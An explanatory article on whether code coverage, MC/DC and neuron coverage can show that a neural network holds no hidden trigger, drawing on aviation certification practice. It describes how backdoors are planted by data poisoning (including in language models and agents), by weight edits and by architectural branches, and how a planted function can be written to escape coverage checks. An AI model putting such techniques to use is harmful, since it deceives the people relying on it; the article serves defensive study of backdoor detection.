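# Neuron coverage and structural test criteria as evidence against hidden triggers in neural networks

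## Hidden triggers, neurons and test suites

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that makes a neural network misbehave in a way somebody planted in advance. Without the pattern the network works normally, so its owner can use it for years without noticing. Anyone who trains a network on data from the web, or downloads a trained one, has reason to want evidence that it contains no such response. Software engineering offers a possible method. Testers of conventional programs record which parts of the code their tests ran, since code that no test ran could do things nobody asked for, and aviation authorities accept these records as support for a program's safety. Researchers have built similar records for neural networks. What these records can show about hidden triggers depends on how a network processes an input.

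### Neurons and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output layer gives the answer. According to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022), the hidden layers between them do most of the computing and often contain millions of neurons.

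Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. For a whole layer *i*, with weights *w* and biases *b*, the rule is

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_0 is the input itself. A very common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs on a set of examples match the labels as closely as possible.

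In an invented example, a neuron has two inputs, the average brightness of an image and the brightness of its bottom-right pixel, both between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.2 and 4, and the bias is −3. An image of average brightness 0.5 with a dark corner pixel gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0 − 3 = −2.9, which ReLU turns into an activation of 0. If the corner pixel is fully bright instead, the sum is 0.1 + 4 − 3 = 1.1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the corner pixel is dark in every ordinary image, the neuron outputs zero for all of them. Now suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by 20 and adds it to the score for the digit 7. The bright pixel then adds 22 to that score, probably enough to make the network choose 7 whatever the image shows. Real triggers need not depend on a single neuron like this.

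### A planted response

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained networks with this kind of behaviour. They started from a standard handwritten-digit classifier, which is small by today's measure but computes 11,776 ReLU activations for each image. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner, which they checked was dark in all the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them whatever label the attacker wanted, and trained on the mixture. With this method, called data poisoning, the attacker doesn't have to work out the weights by hand because training sets them.

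Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wants. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false target. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the attack, and the attack success rate was at least 99.9%. In another version, the network was trained to label each triggered digit as the next one up. Its error on clean images was slightly lower than that of the network trained without the attack (0.48% against 0.50%), and its attack success rate was above 99%.

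They repeated the experiment with American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned one, and misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake when they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office. In another version, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer with an unpoisoned detector for comparison might have been suspicious of that drop, but could not have identified the trigger from it.

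A hidden trigger is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, distinguish the two by how many images they work on: an adversarial alteration fits one image and fails on others, while the same trigger sends arbitrary images to the attacker's class. This distinction has exceptions, since Gu and colleagues already knew of "universal" alterations that fool a network on many images. It is safer to distinguish them by origin. Adversarial examples exploit a weakness that nobody planted and that honestly trained networks have, whereas a trigger exists only if someone tampered with the model or with what went into it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, add a practical difference: anyone may search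 for adversarial examples, but an attacker can build a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use.

An ordinary bug is unplanned and appears whenever its conditions happen to occur, so one that affects many users has a fair chance of showing up in a broad set of tests. An attacker chooses the conditions for a hidden trigger so that they don't occur in those tests.

### Ways in, and how much poison they take

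Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, distinguish three targets for an attacker: the training data, the weights and the architecture. BadNets poisons the training data. Someone who holds the trained model can instead edit its weights or train it further towards a malicious goal. An architectural backdoor is an extra branch in the network that stays dormant until a certain pattern appears in the input. Because the branch does not depend on learned weights, retraining may not remove it. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment by Langford and others, who reset all the weights of a network and retrained it on clean images. The architectural trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, while a BadNets-style trigger worked less than 2% of the time.

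Poisoning training data requires the least access, and the evidence on it has changed considerably. Gu and colleagues reported success when 10% of the training images were poisoned. Nobody outside a large AI company could supply 10% of a modern language model's training data. If attackers needed even a small fixed percentage, bigger models would be safer because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights and biases). Larger models received proportionally more text.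 Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The team then measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's output. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

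Gibberish is simple to teach, and Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger survives the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the initial text poisoned, their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of triggered prompts. With a second kind of trigger, the figure was about 10%. At 0.0005% poisoning, the effect was faint and based on a single training run.

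The number of poisoned examples needed to install a trigger is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs of fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a working trigger, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Working triggers became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example can suffice if the attacker knows some general facts about the data and the training procedure, but it does not examine whether anyone would notice such an unusual example.

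Adding clean data may do little to weaken a backdoor, and can even strengthen it. Souly and colleagues saw little effect in fine-tuning, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data makes things worse. They trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't establish whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the digits, while the clean images show that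 it goes with the patch. The number of poisoned examples mattered in their experiments too, since the backdoor still required a minimum number.

An outsider also has to get the poison into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. Few pages accept comments, and filters discard most of those that do, so text aimed at a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues judge feasible for automated commenting software. Screening the data is worth doing, but on these numbers it cannot settle whether a model is poisoned, so someone still has to test the finished model.

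### What a clean score leaves out

A test suite is the set of inputs that a tester runs. The tester also needs an oracle, which is any way of telling that an output is wrong, such as a label, a written requirement or a second model to compare with. For an image classifier, the suite is usually a few thousand images held back from training, the oracle is their labels, and the result is the clean accuracy.

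Suppose the suite has 10,000 images and the network gets 99.5% of them right, which leaves 50 errors. If the trigger appears by accident in one ordinary image in a million, the chance that the suite contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Even then, the tester counts perhaps 51 errors instead of 50. In the digit images of Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a bright corner, which no ordinary image had, so the chance was zero. Poisoning can also leave accuracy almost unchanged in much larger models. On a set of standard benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% at the largest size and the clean model 58.3%.

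A good score on clean data rules out clumsy attacks, but it is very weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a trigger. In *SilentCall*, models trained on too much poisoned data relative to clean data also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes such models easy to catch.

Choosing test inputs more cleverly does not always help. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that has a contractor train its loan classifier. The contractor adds a component that checks whether the application contains a valid digital signature, hidden in minor details such as the last digits of the amount, and approves the loan if it does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.

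*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits this pessimism. If the trigger condition entered the model only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can also learn the condition by repeating the training. But some of those examples must contain the trigger, and a tester with a clean suite has none that do. The proof also does not cover triggers that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

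In the digit case, at least, the tests missed the trigger because the suite contained no input with it, not because of a problem with the oracle. A 3 with a bright corner pixel is still a 3, so a tester who had fed one to the poisoned network would have seen at once that the answer was wrong. Accuracy on a test suite gives no information about inputs missing from that suite.

Structural coverage measures the share of a program's or network's internal elements that a test suite has exercised, under a stated rule for what counts as exercised. In a conventional program those elements might be branches, the alternative paths the code can take. An instruction to approve any loan whose amount ends in 37 cents would show up as a branch that no test had taken, even if every test passed. Similarly, the invented neuron with the bias of −3 would have zero activation on every clean image, and a tester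 with a record of activations could ask what it was for. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide their signature check from someone who reads the model's internals, but for two simple kinds of network they construct other backdoors that even a full reading cannot feasibly reveal. Checking which internal elements the tests exercised could provide the evidence that a clean score lacks if triggers generally depend on elements that clean inputs leave idle, and if activating those elements would expose the misbehaviour.

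## How code coverage counts against unintended functions in ordinary software

Makers of airliner software have relied on this kind of evidence for decades. Regulators in the United States and Europe approve such software mainly under DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. Both versions classify software by what could happen if it malfunctions, from level A, where an error could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must give more evidence at higher levels that their tests exercised the code.

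### Statements, decisions and conditions

A statement is a single instruction in a program. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and", "or" or "not", such as "speed is below 80". A decision is a true-or-false expression made up of one or more conditions, such as "speed is below 80 and the wheels are down". *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes three coverage measures that DO-178B requires at different levels, and DO-178C assigns them to the same levels.

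| Measure | What the tests must have done | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Made every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also made every condition both true and false, and shown that each one can change the outcome of its decision on its own | A |

Statement coverage is weak. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which a single test runs every statement, and the test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line. Decision coverage is better but can miss a condition. For the decision "A or B", a tester can get both outcomes by making A true and then false while B stays false. Those two tests would also pass if the code ignored B. MC/DC requires a third test, in which B is true and A is false.

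Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, work through the decision "A and B and C", which needs four tests:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Comparing test 1 with tests 3 and 4 shows the same for B and C. A chain of n conditions joined by "and" therefore needs n + 1 tests, one with every condition true and one for each condition with only that condition false. For decisions that mix "and" with "or", n + 1 is the usual minimum. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* describes a looser variant that lets the other conditions change as long as they don't influence the outcome, so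 it can need fewer tests. A plain chain of "and" still needs n + 1 tests under this variant, because a single false condition hides the effect of all the others.

Testing every combination of n conditions would take 2^n tests. For 36 conditions, that is about 69 billion tests, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC needs about 37 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of some 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne systems. About four fifths had a single condition, but 42 had 16 or more, and the longest had 76. MC/DC is attractive because it needs so few tests, and researchers have since adapted it to pairs of neurons.

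### Requirements first, code second

Developers under DO-178C base their tests on the requirements, which are written statements of what the software should do, rather than on the code. They write tests for each requirement, including tests with abnormal inputs, and only then measure coverage. A tool typically inserts small probes into the program, reruns the tests and records which parts ran.

The tests almost never reach all the code, and the developers have to explain each gap. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible explanations. A requirement may call for the code although nobody wrote a test for it, in which case the developers write one. The code may do something essential that nobody wrote down, so they add the missing requirement and derive a test from it. The code may be extraneous or dead, which means it traces to no requirement and the software doesn't need it.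 The developers normally have to remove such code, although NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* has engineers first work out what it does and weigh the downsides of leaving it in place. The code may also be deactivated, which means the developers included it on purpose but it should not run in this configuration, such as a feature for another aircraft. They then have to show that it can't switch on by accident.

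The coverage tool only shows which code the tests didn't run, and people have to judge which of these explanations applies. Somebody who planted a function could try to pass it off as a diagnostic feature for another configuration, or slip in a requirement that justifies it.

Writing tests from requirements also keeps them from repeating the code's mistakes. A tester who writes a test by reading a branch will tend to accept whatever the branch does as correct. RTCA's guidance on DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, gives this as a reason not to accept tests written from the code. A tester working from the code could run a planted branch, see it do what it was planted to do, and record a pass.

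According to the same guidance, a companion document called DO-248A, tests derived from requirements can show that the software does what it should, but they may never run code that no requirement mentions, and such code could do something unsafe. If the tests show that every intended function works, and coverage analysis shows that they also reached and adequately tested all the code, the two results together give, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen quote it, "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions". DO-248A describes coverage only as support for a demonstration, not as a proof.

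Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, represent the requirements and the program as two overlapping shapes. Checking that every requirement has a test generally finds requirements that the program fails to implement, but generally misses parts of the program that correspond to no requirement. Measuring code coverage generally finds those extra parts of the program, but generally misses the unimplemented requirements.

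Chilenski and Kurtz also consider at which stage to measure coverage. A compiler translates the source code that people write into code that a machine can run, and a function can be added along the way. Coverage of the source code would not reveal a function that appears only in the finished program. They find that coverage at any one stage is incomplete, and that no stage is better overall.

### A planted branch

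Suppose a display unit receives messages that contain the aircraft's altitude and 20 on-off flags. Somebody has added a line to its program:

if f1 and f2 and … and f20 then altitude := altitude − 1000

If all 20 flags are on, the pilot sees an altitude 1,000 feet too low. Ordinary messages have a few flags on at most, so every ordinary test passes. Even if a tester set the flags at random, each test would have a one in 1,048,576 (2^20) chance of hitting that combination.

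The coverage report still shows the line as untested after the first round of tests, without anyone having to discover the combination. The subtraction never ran and the decision never came out true, so statement coverage and decision coverage both have a gap. An engineer looks for the requirement behind the line and finds none.

If the developers insist on full MC/DC for this decision, they need 21 tests. In twenty of them, exactly one flag is off and the displayed altitude is correct. The remaining test has every flag on, which is the attacker's key. The tester can work out this combination by reading the code instead of searching through a million combinations. When the tester runs that test, the display is wrong by 1,000 feet, which is clearly an error because the software is required to show the altitude as received.

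In this example MC/DC adds little, since statement coverage alone would have found the gap. It helps more when an attacker hides the function inside a decision that the program needs anyway. For example, a maintenance panel might unlock if "the PIN is correct or the serial number is 7391". Testers enter a correct PIN and a wrong one. Every statement has run and the decision has come out both ways, but MC/DC is still incomplete because no test has shown that the serial number alone can unlock the panel.

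An attacker could also make the key impossible to read from the code. Instead of checking 20 flags, the program could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the message and compare it with a stored value. Nobody could feasibly recover the message from the fingerprint, so no tester could write a test that runs the hidden branch. But the branch would still show up as untested, and the developers would have to explain it. The same would be true of the signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues imagine in a loan classifier, if the contractor wrote it as an ordinary branch.

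### The same function in a table

Now suppose the attacker writes the display program differently. It reads the 20 flags as a binary number between 0 and 1,048,575, looks up an offset at that position in a table and adds it to the altitude:

offset := table[flags]

altitude := altitude + offset

Every entry in the table is zero except the last, which is −1000. This version gives the same output as the branch for every possible message. But both statements run on every message and the code contains no decision, so the first test brings these lines to 100% on all three measures.

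The planted function is now stored in a number instead of an instruction, and none of the three measures counts numbers. A neural network's weights are also numbers read by a fixed set of instructions.

An engineer could quickly find a single −1000 among a million zeros by searching the table. It would be much harder to spot in a table of sensor corrections, where every entry is different and none is zero, because the engineer would need to know what each entry ought to be. Under DO-178C, developers should verify such data files separately from the code by checking the values against requirements, but a perfect coverage score contributes nothing to that check.

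Another possible repair is to measure coverage by table entry and require the tests to read each entry at least once. After 10,000 tests, the list of unread entries would almost certainly include the planted one, along with at least 1,038,575 harmless ones. The branch stood out because it was the only unexplained gap in a program whose other parts had all run. A finer measure can make the hidden function show up as a gap again, but it can also create more harmless gaps than anyone could investigate.

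### The argument in three premises

The reasoning from coverage to the absence of a hidden trigger can be written as three premises:

- P1: The tests exercised every structural element.
- P2: A trigger response needs an element that clean inputs leave unexercised.
- P3: Exercising that element would reveal the misbehaviour.

If no test revealed any misbehaviour, P1, P2 and P3 together imply that there is no hidden trigger. A hidden trigger would need some element that clean inputs don't exercise (P2). Some test would have exercised that element (P1), so the tester would have seen the misbehaviour (P3).

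With the planted branch, P2 and P3 are true, and P1 is false until somebody closes the coverage gap. The argument is most useful here, because the failure of P1 identifies the exact line that needs an explanation. With the table, P2 is false, because the response to the key uses only the lookup and the addition, which every clean message also exercises. P1 is true and the coverage record is accurate, but the conclusion is false.

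P2 can also fail in plain logic, without any table. Hayhurst and Veerhusen consider a requirement "A and (B or C)" that a programmer has wrongly written as "(A and B) or C". They give four tests that achieve full MC/DC on both versions and produce the same outputs on both. The versions differ only when A is false and C is true, and none of the four tests has that combination. If A stands for the pilot's consent, the faulty program can act without it whenever C is true. The tests miss this because MC/DC requires each condition to be both true and false and to show its own effect, but does not require every combination of conditions.

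P3 depends on the oracle, the tester's means of telling that an output is wrong. Under a note in DO-248A, code counts as exercised only if somebody has also compared its behaviour with the requirements it traces to. A program fully exercised in this sense has passed a meaningful check, but a coverage tool records only which lines ran, so people have to make the comparison themselves.

### How well coverage finds faults

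Aviation developers have long complained about MC/DC. In a 1999 survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen report, 74% of respondents called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive, and many doubted that it found errors. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) examined these complaints using a program of about 6,000 lines that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. They tested the program against its specification, measured MC/DC, and wrote more tests to fill the gaps in coverage.

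Much of the unexercised code handled errors, such as a failed sensor, that the first tests had not simulated. One gap was a function that nothing called and the satellite didn't need. Another was a branch, absent from the specification, that switched the satellite directly from one operating mode to another. Nobody had planted this branch, but a planted function would look much the same in a coverage report.

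The gaps also exposed an error in code that had been running all along. The program was supposed to choose between two sets of figures for the satellite's mass distribution, depending on whether its solar panels had unfolded. Because of a leftover from an older version, it always chose the set for folded panels. The first tests ran this faulty choice repeatedly, but the two sets were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally. P3 failed because the effect was too small for the oracle to detect. The error came to light because coverage showed that the program never chose the other set.

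The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that it was worth it, but warn that their evidence comes from only one program.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports a less favourable result from a much larger study. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. To measure how well a suite finds faults, they made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many of these "mutants" the suite caught.

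Suites with higher coverage generally caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell to low or moderate. For one program, Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero, where 1 means that coverage ranks the suites perfectly. A stricter measure of coverage made almost no difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

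In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, dispute comparing test suites at a fixed size. Coverage and size rise together, so holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. Developers also don't pick a number of tests and then draw them at random. Chen and colleagues instead built suites for 231 real faults by adding tests only when they increased coverage. On average, these suites found the fault more often than random suites of the same size.

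This partly restores the case for using coverage to choose tests, but another of their experiments counts against P3. When they reduced suites that detected a fault to smaller suites with the same coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it. The remaining tests still exercised the same parts of the program, but not with inputs that exposed the fault.

These correlations don't apply directly to unintended functions. A mutant is a small error in code that has a purpose, and tests can run that code many times without detecting the error. A planted branch is extra code that serves no requirement. It can show up as a coverage gap while no test has run it, so coverage may be considerably better at finding such code than at predicting how many ordinary faults a suite will catch. The satellite study supports this, though only with a few accidental examples. The random suites of Inozemtseva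 and Holmes also rarely reached very high coverage, whereas aviation developers have to account for every gap.

A more serious problem for the coverage argument is that the score depends on how the program is written. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) show this with a small program that computes "(x or y) and z". It can be written as one statement, or as two, where the first stores the result of "x or y" and the second combines it with z. If z is false, the output is false whatever x and y are. In the two-statement version, tests with z false still count towards covering "x or y", even though its result cannot affect the output. They give four tests that achieve full MC/DC on this version and would all pass even if the "or" should have been an "and". Any suite that achieves MC/DC on the one-statement version would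 catch the mistake.

Gay and colleagues compared two equivalent versions of each of four real avionics systems, one written with many short statements and the other with long ones. Test suites that covered the version with short statements as fully as possible reached only 13% to 68% MC/DC on the other. They also found 18% to 99% fewer faults there than suites built for the long statements. The suites built for long statements had at least 125% more tests, so a developer can save a good deal of money by splitting decisions into short statements. Gay and colleagues call this cheating and recommend measuring MC/DC on the version with long statements.

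A developer who splits decisions to save money isn't trying to hide anything. Someone who plants a function can choose how to write it just as freely, and has a stronger reason to do so. The lookup table is the extreme case, because it removes the decision altogether.

In 2010, Hicks and colleagues proposed unused circuit identification, a method that looks for malicious logic in a chip design before the chip is manufactured. It runs the designer's ordinary tests and flags circuitry that did not affect any result. A malicious circuit that waits for a rare signal should be flagged, much like a branch of code that no test enters. Other work soon showed that the method misses some malicious circuits. An attacker can build one whose parts all affect something during ordinary tests, so that none looks unused, but which misbehaves only on a combination of signals that the tests never produce.

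## Why code coverage says little about a trained network

A trained network usually comes in two parts, a file of weights and biases and a program that does the arithmetic with them. For ReLU neurons, the core of the program can be this short:

```
for each layer
    for each neuron in the layer
        sum := bias of the neuron
        for each number the neuron receives
            sum := sum + weight × number
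        if sum < 0 then sum := 0
        pass on sum as the activation
```

A network may have billions of weights, but the program stays the same length because the loops repeat these few lines with different numbers. Processing one image runs every line. Apart from the loops' own counters, the only decision is "sum < 0". The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues poisoned computes 11,776 ReLU activations for each image, so a single image gives both outcomes as long as one sum is negative and another is not. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC is equivalent to decision coverage here. A programmer can also write the line as sum := max(0, sum), which leaves no decision to cover.

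### Full coverage from one input

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% structural coverage of a neural network. They explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. When a program skips a branch, the code in that branch doesn't run, but a neuron with an activation of zero has still gone through all its multiplications.

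*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) compared code coverage with neuron coverage on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, using ten randomly chosen test inputs per network. Code coverage was the share of lines that ran in the Python code for training and testing. Neuron coverage was the share of neurons whose output, rescaled to between 0 and 1 where necessary, exceeded 0.75 on at least one of the ten inputs.

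| Task of the three networks | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 100% for all three | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 100% for all three | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Steering a car | 100% for all three | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 100% for all three | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 100% for all three | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

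For most of the networks, one random input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test suite is. Their figures do show that code coverage is a poor measure, since a score that reaches 100% on any ten inputs can't distinguish a good test suite from a poor one. But neuron coverage isn't a better measure just because its scores are lower. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 could lower them further without making neuron coverage any better at finding faults.

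Code coverage remains useful for the program around the network. If somebody added a line that overrides the network's answer whenever the corner pixel has a certain value, that line would show up as untested, like the planted line in the altitude display. A trigger in the weights adds no line, so the same program can run both the poisoned digit classifier and a clean one, and the same ten images can give 100% code coverage in both cases. P1 is then true of the code, but P2 is false, as with the lookup table.

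An architectural backdoor does add code, because it adds an extra branch to the network. An "if" statement that no clean input satisfies leaves code that clean tests never run, which coverage reveals, but the attacker can avoid this by using arithmetic that runs every time and comes out as zero on clean inputs.

### Weights as parameter data

DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a set of values, such as a configuration table, that changes what software does without changing its compiled code. Weights seem to fit this description. As with the altitude table, none of the three coverage measures applies to the contents of such a file, so developers have to show separately that the file is correct and complete.

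Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel considered and rejected this route for neural networks in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). It requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues judge this practical for small, simple sets of values but impossible for a large network, because people cannot read the meaning of its weights. Nobody can say in advance what a particular weight should be, so an engineer cannot spot a wrong one the way they could spot a stray −1000 among zeros.

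They propose treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, which in DO-178C are the detailed design from which programmers write the code. Training happens before software development starts, so the programmers have an exact description of the arithmetic to implement.

This is a sensible way to get the code right, but it does not help against hidden triggers. If the network already contains a trigger, a faithful implementation will contain it too, and every line of code will still trace to a requirement. The same goes for an architectural backdoor, since the extra branch is part of the design that the programmers receive. Somebody would have to find the problem earlier, by comparing the network with the written requirements for the system. Dmitriev and colleagues expect tests on data to help with that comparison, but clean test data does not contain the trigger.

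### Counting each ReLU as a branch

A reasonable objection is that a ReLU is effectively a branch, since it does one thing when its sum is positive and another when it is negative. The short program has only one decision because the loop uses the same line for every neuron. As Gay and colleagues showed for avionics software, a coverage score depends on how the programmer writes the code. A programmer could write the digit classifier without loops, with a separate "if" for each of its 11,776 activations. The network would give the same answers, but 100% coverage would be harder to reach.

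In that version, the invented neuron with the bias of −3 would stand out, because its sum would be negative on every clean image. Decision coverage would require each "if" to be true at least once and false at least once. That makes 23,552 requirements, and one image meets half of them. This is close to neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, so recording neurons separately recovers some information that ordinary code coverage loses.

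A trigger could depend on a combination of neurons that each respond to ordinary inputs too. To rule this out, a tester would need to cover every pattern of neurons that are on (positive) and off (zero). With n neurons, there are up to 2^n patterns. For 100 neurons, that is about 1.27 × 10^30 patterns, which would take about 40 million billion years to test at a million per second.

Not all of these patterns can occur, because the neurons share their inputs. Take a single layer of 100 neurons that receives only one number. Each neuron switches on or off at one value of that number. The 100 switching points divide the number line into at most 101 stretches, so there are at most 101 patterns. If the layer receives two numbers, each neuron switches along a straight line in a plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. In general, a layer of n neurons with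 d inputs has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. Five inputs allow about 79 million patterns for 100 neurons, and ten inputs allow about 19 trillion.

Covering every pattern of one layer might therefore be feasible for a small controller that reads two sensors, although further layers would divide the regions again. The limit does not help with images. A digit image has 784 pixels, more than the 100 neurons in the example, so the upper limit is again 2^100.

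Each test produces one pattern, so 10,000 tests cover at most 10,000 patterns. So many patterns are possible that an ordinary new image could easily produce one that no test had covered. As with the unread table entries, there would be too many harmless gaps to investigate.

Even complete coverage of the patterns wouldn't establish P3. While the same neurons stay on, the network's scores are weighted sums of its inputs and can still vary a great deal. In the invented example, an image with average brightness 0.5 and a corner pixel of brightness 0.8 gives the neuron a sum of 0.1 + 3.2 − 3 = 0.3, which adds 6 to the score for the digit 7. That may well be too little to change the answer. A fully bright corner adds 22. The neuron is on in both images, and if the other neurons also stay as they were, the pattern is the same, so a tester could cover it with the first image and see nothing wrong.

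### Gaps that nobody can explain

Suppose a tester checks neurons individually and finds one that stayed at zero in every test. If the tests had missed part of an ordinary program, the developers would look for the requirement behind that part. Their search depends on traceability, a documented link between each piece of the program and the requirements it serves.

A network has no such links below the level of the whole model. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that matching individual weights to functions is practically impossible, because a training algorithm set all the weights together. Cofer (2023) makes the same point about layers and neurons in a presentation on trustworthy machine learning, and adds that no line of the code represents a design choice that can be traced to a specific requirement.

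The idle neuron might respond to a yellow sticker on a stop sign, or to snow, which the test photographs happened not to include. The coverage record looks the same in both cases, so the developers can't use it to decide whether to keep the neuron and run more tests, or remove it and find out who trained the network.

Pei and colleagues are more hopeful that single neurons can be interpreted. They cite research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect a different feature of the input, and illustrate this with a simplified network whose neurons carry labels such as "nose" and "red". With reliable labels, an engineer could ask why a sign classifier needed a neuron for yellow squares. But real networks don't come with labels, so someone would have to work out and check each one.

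Neurons that activate during testing, like those that stay idle, trace to no requirement. No test can therefore exercise them in the strict sense of DO-248A, which calls for a comparison with requirements. A tester can compare the whole network's output with a label, but this checks the model as a whole rather than any of its parts.

### What aviation bodies ask for instead

Dmitriev and colleagues avoid these problems by staying at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage and its objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. They show that developers could meet all the remaining objectives with ordinary methods. At higher levels, they write, developers could still achieve structural coverage, but it would not represent what the network does, and finding unintended functions would take additional work, which they leave for later.

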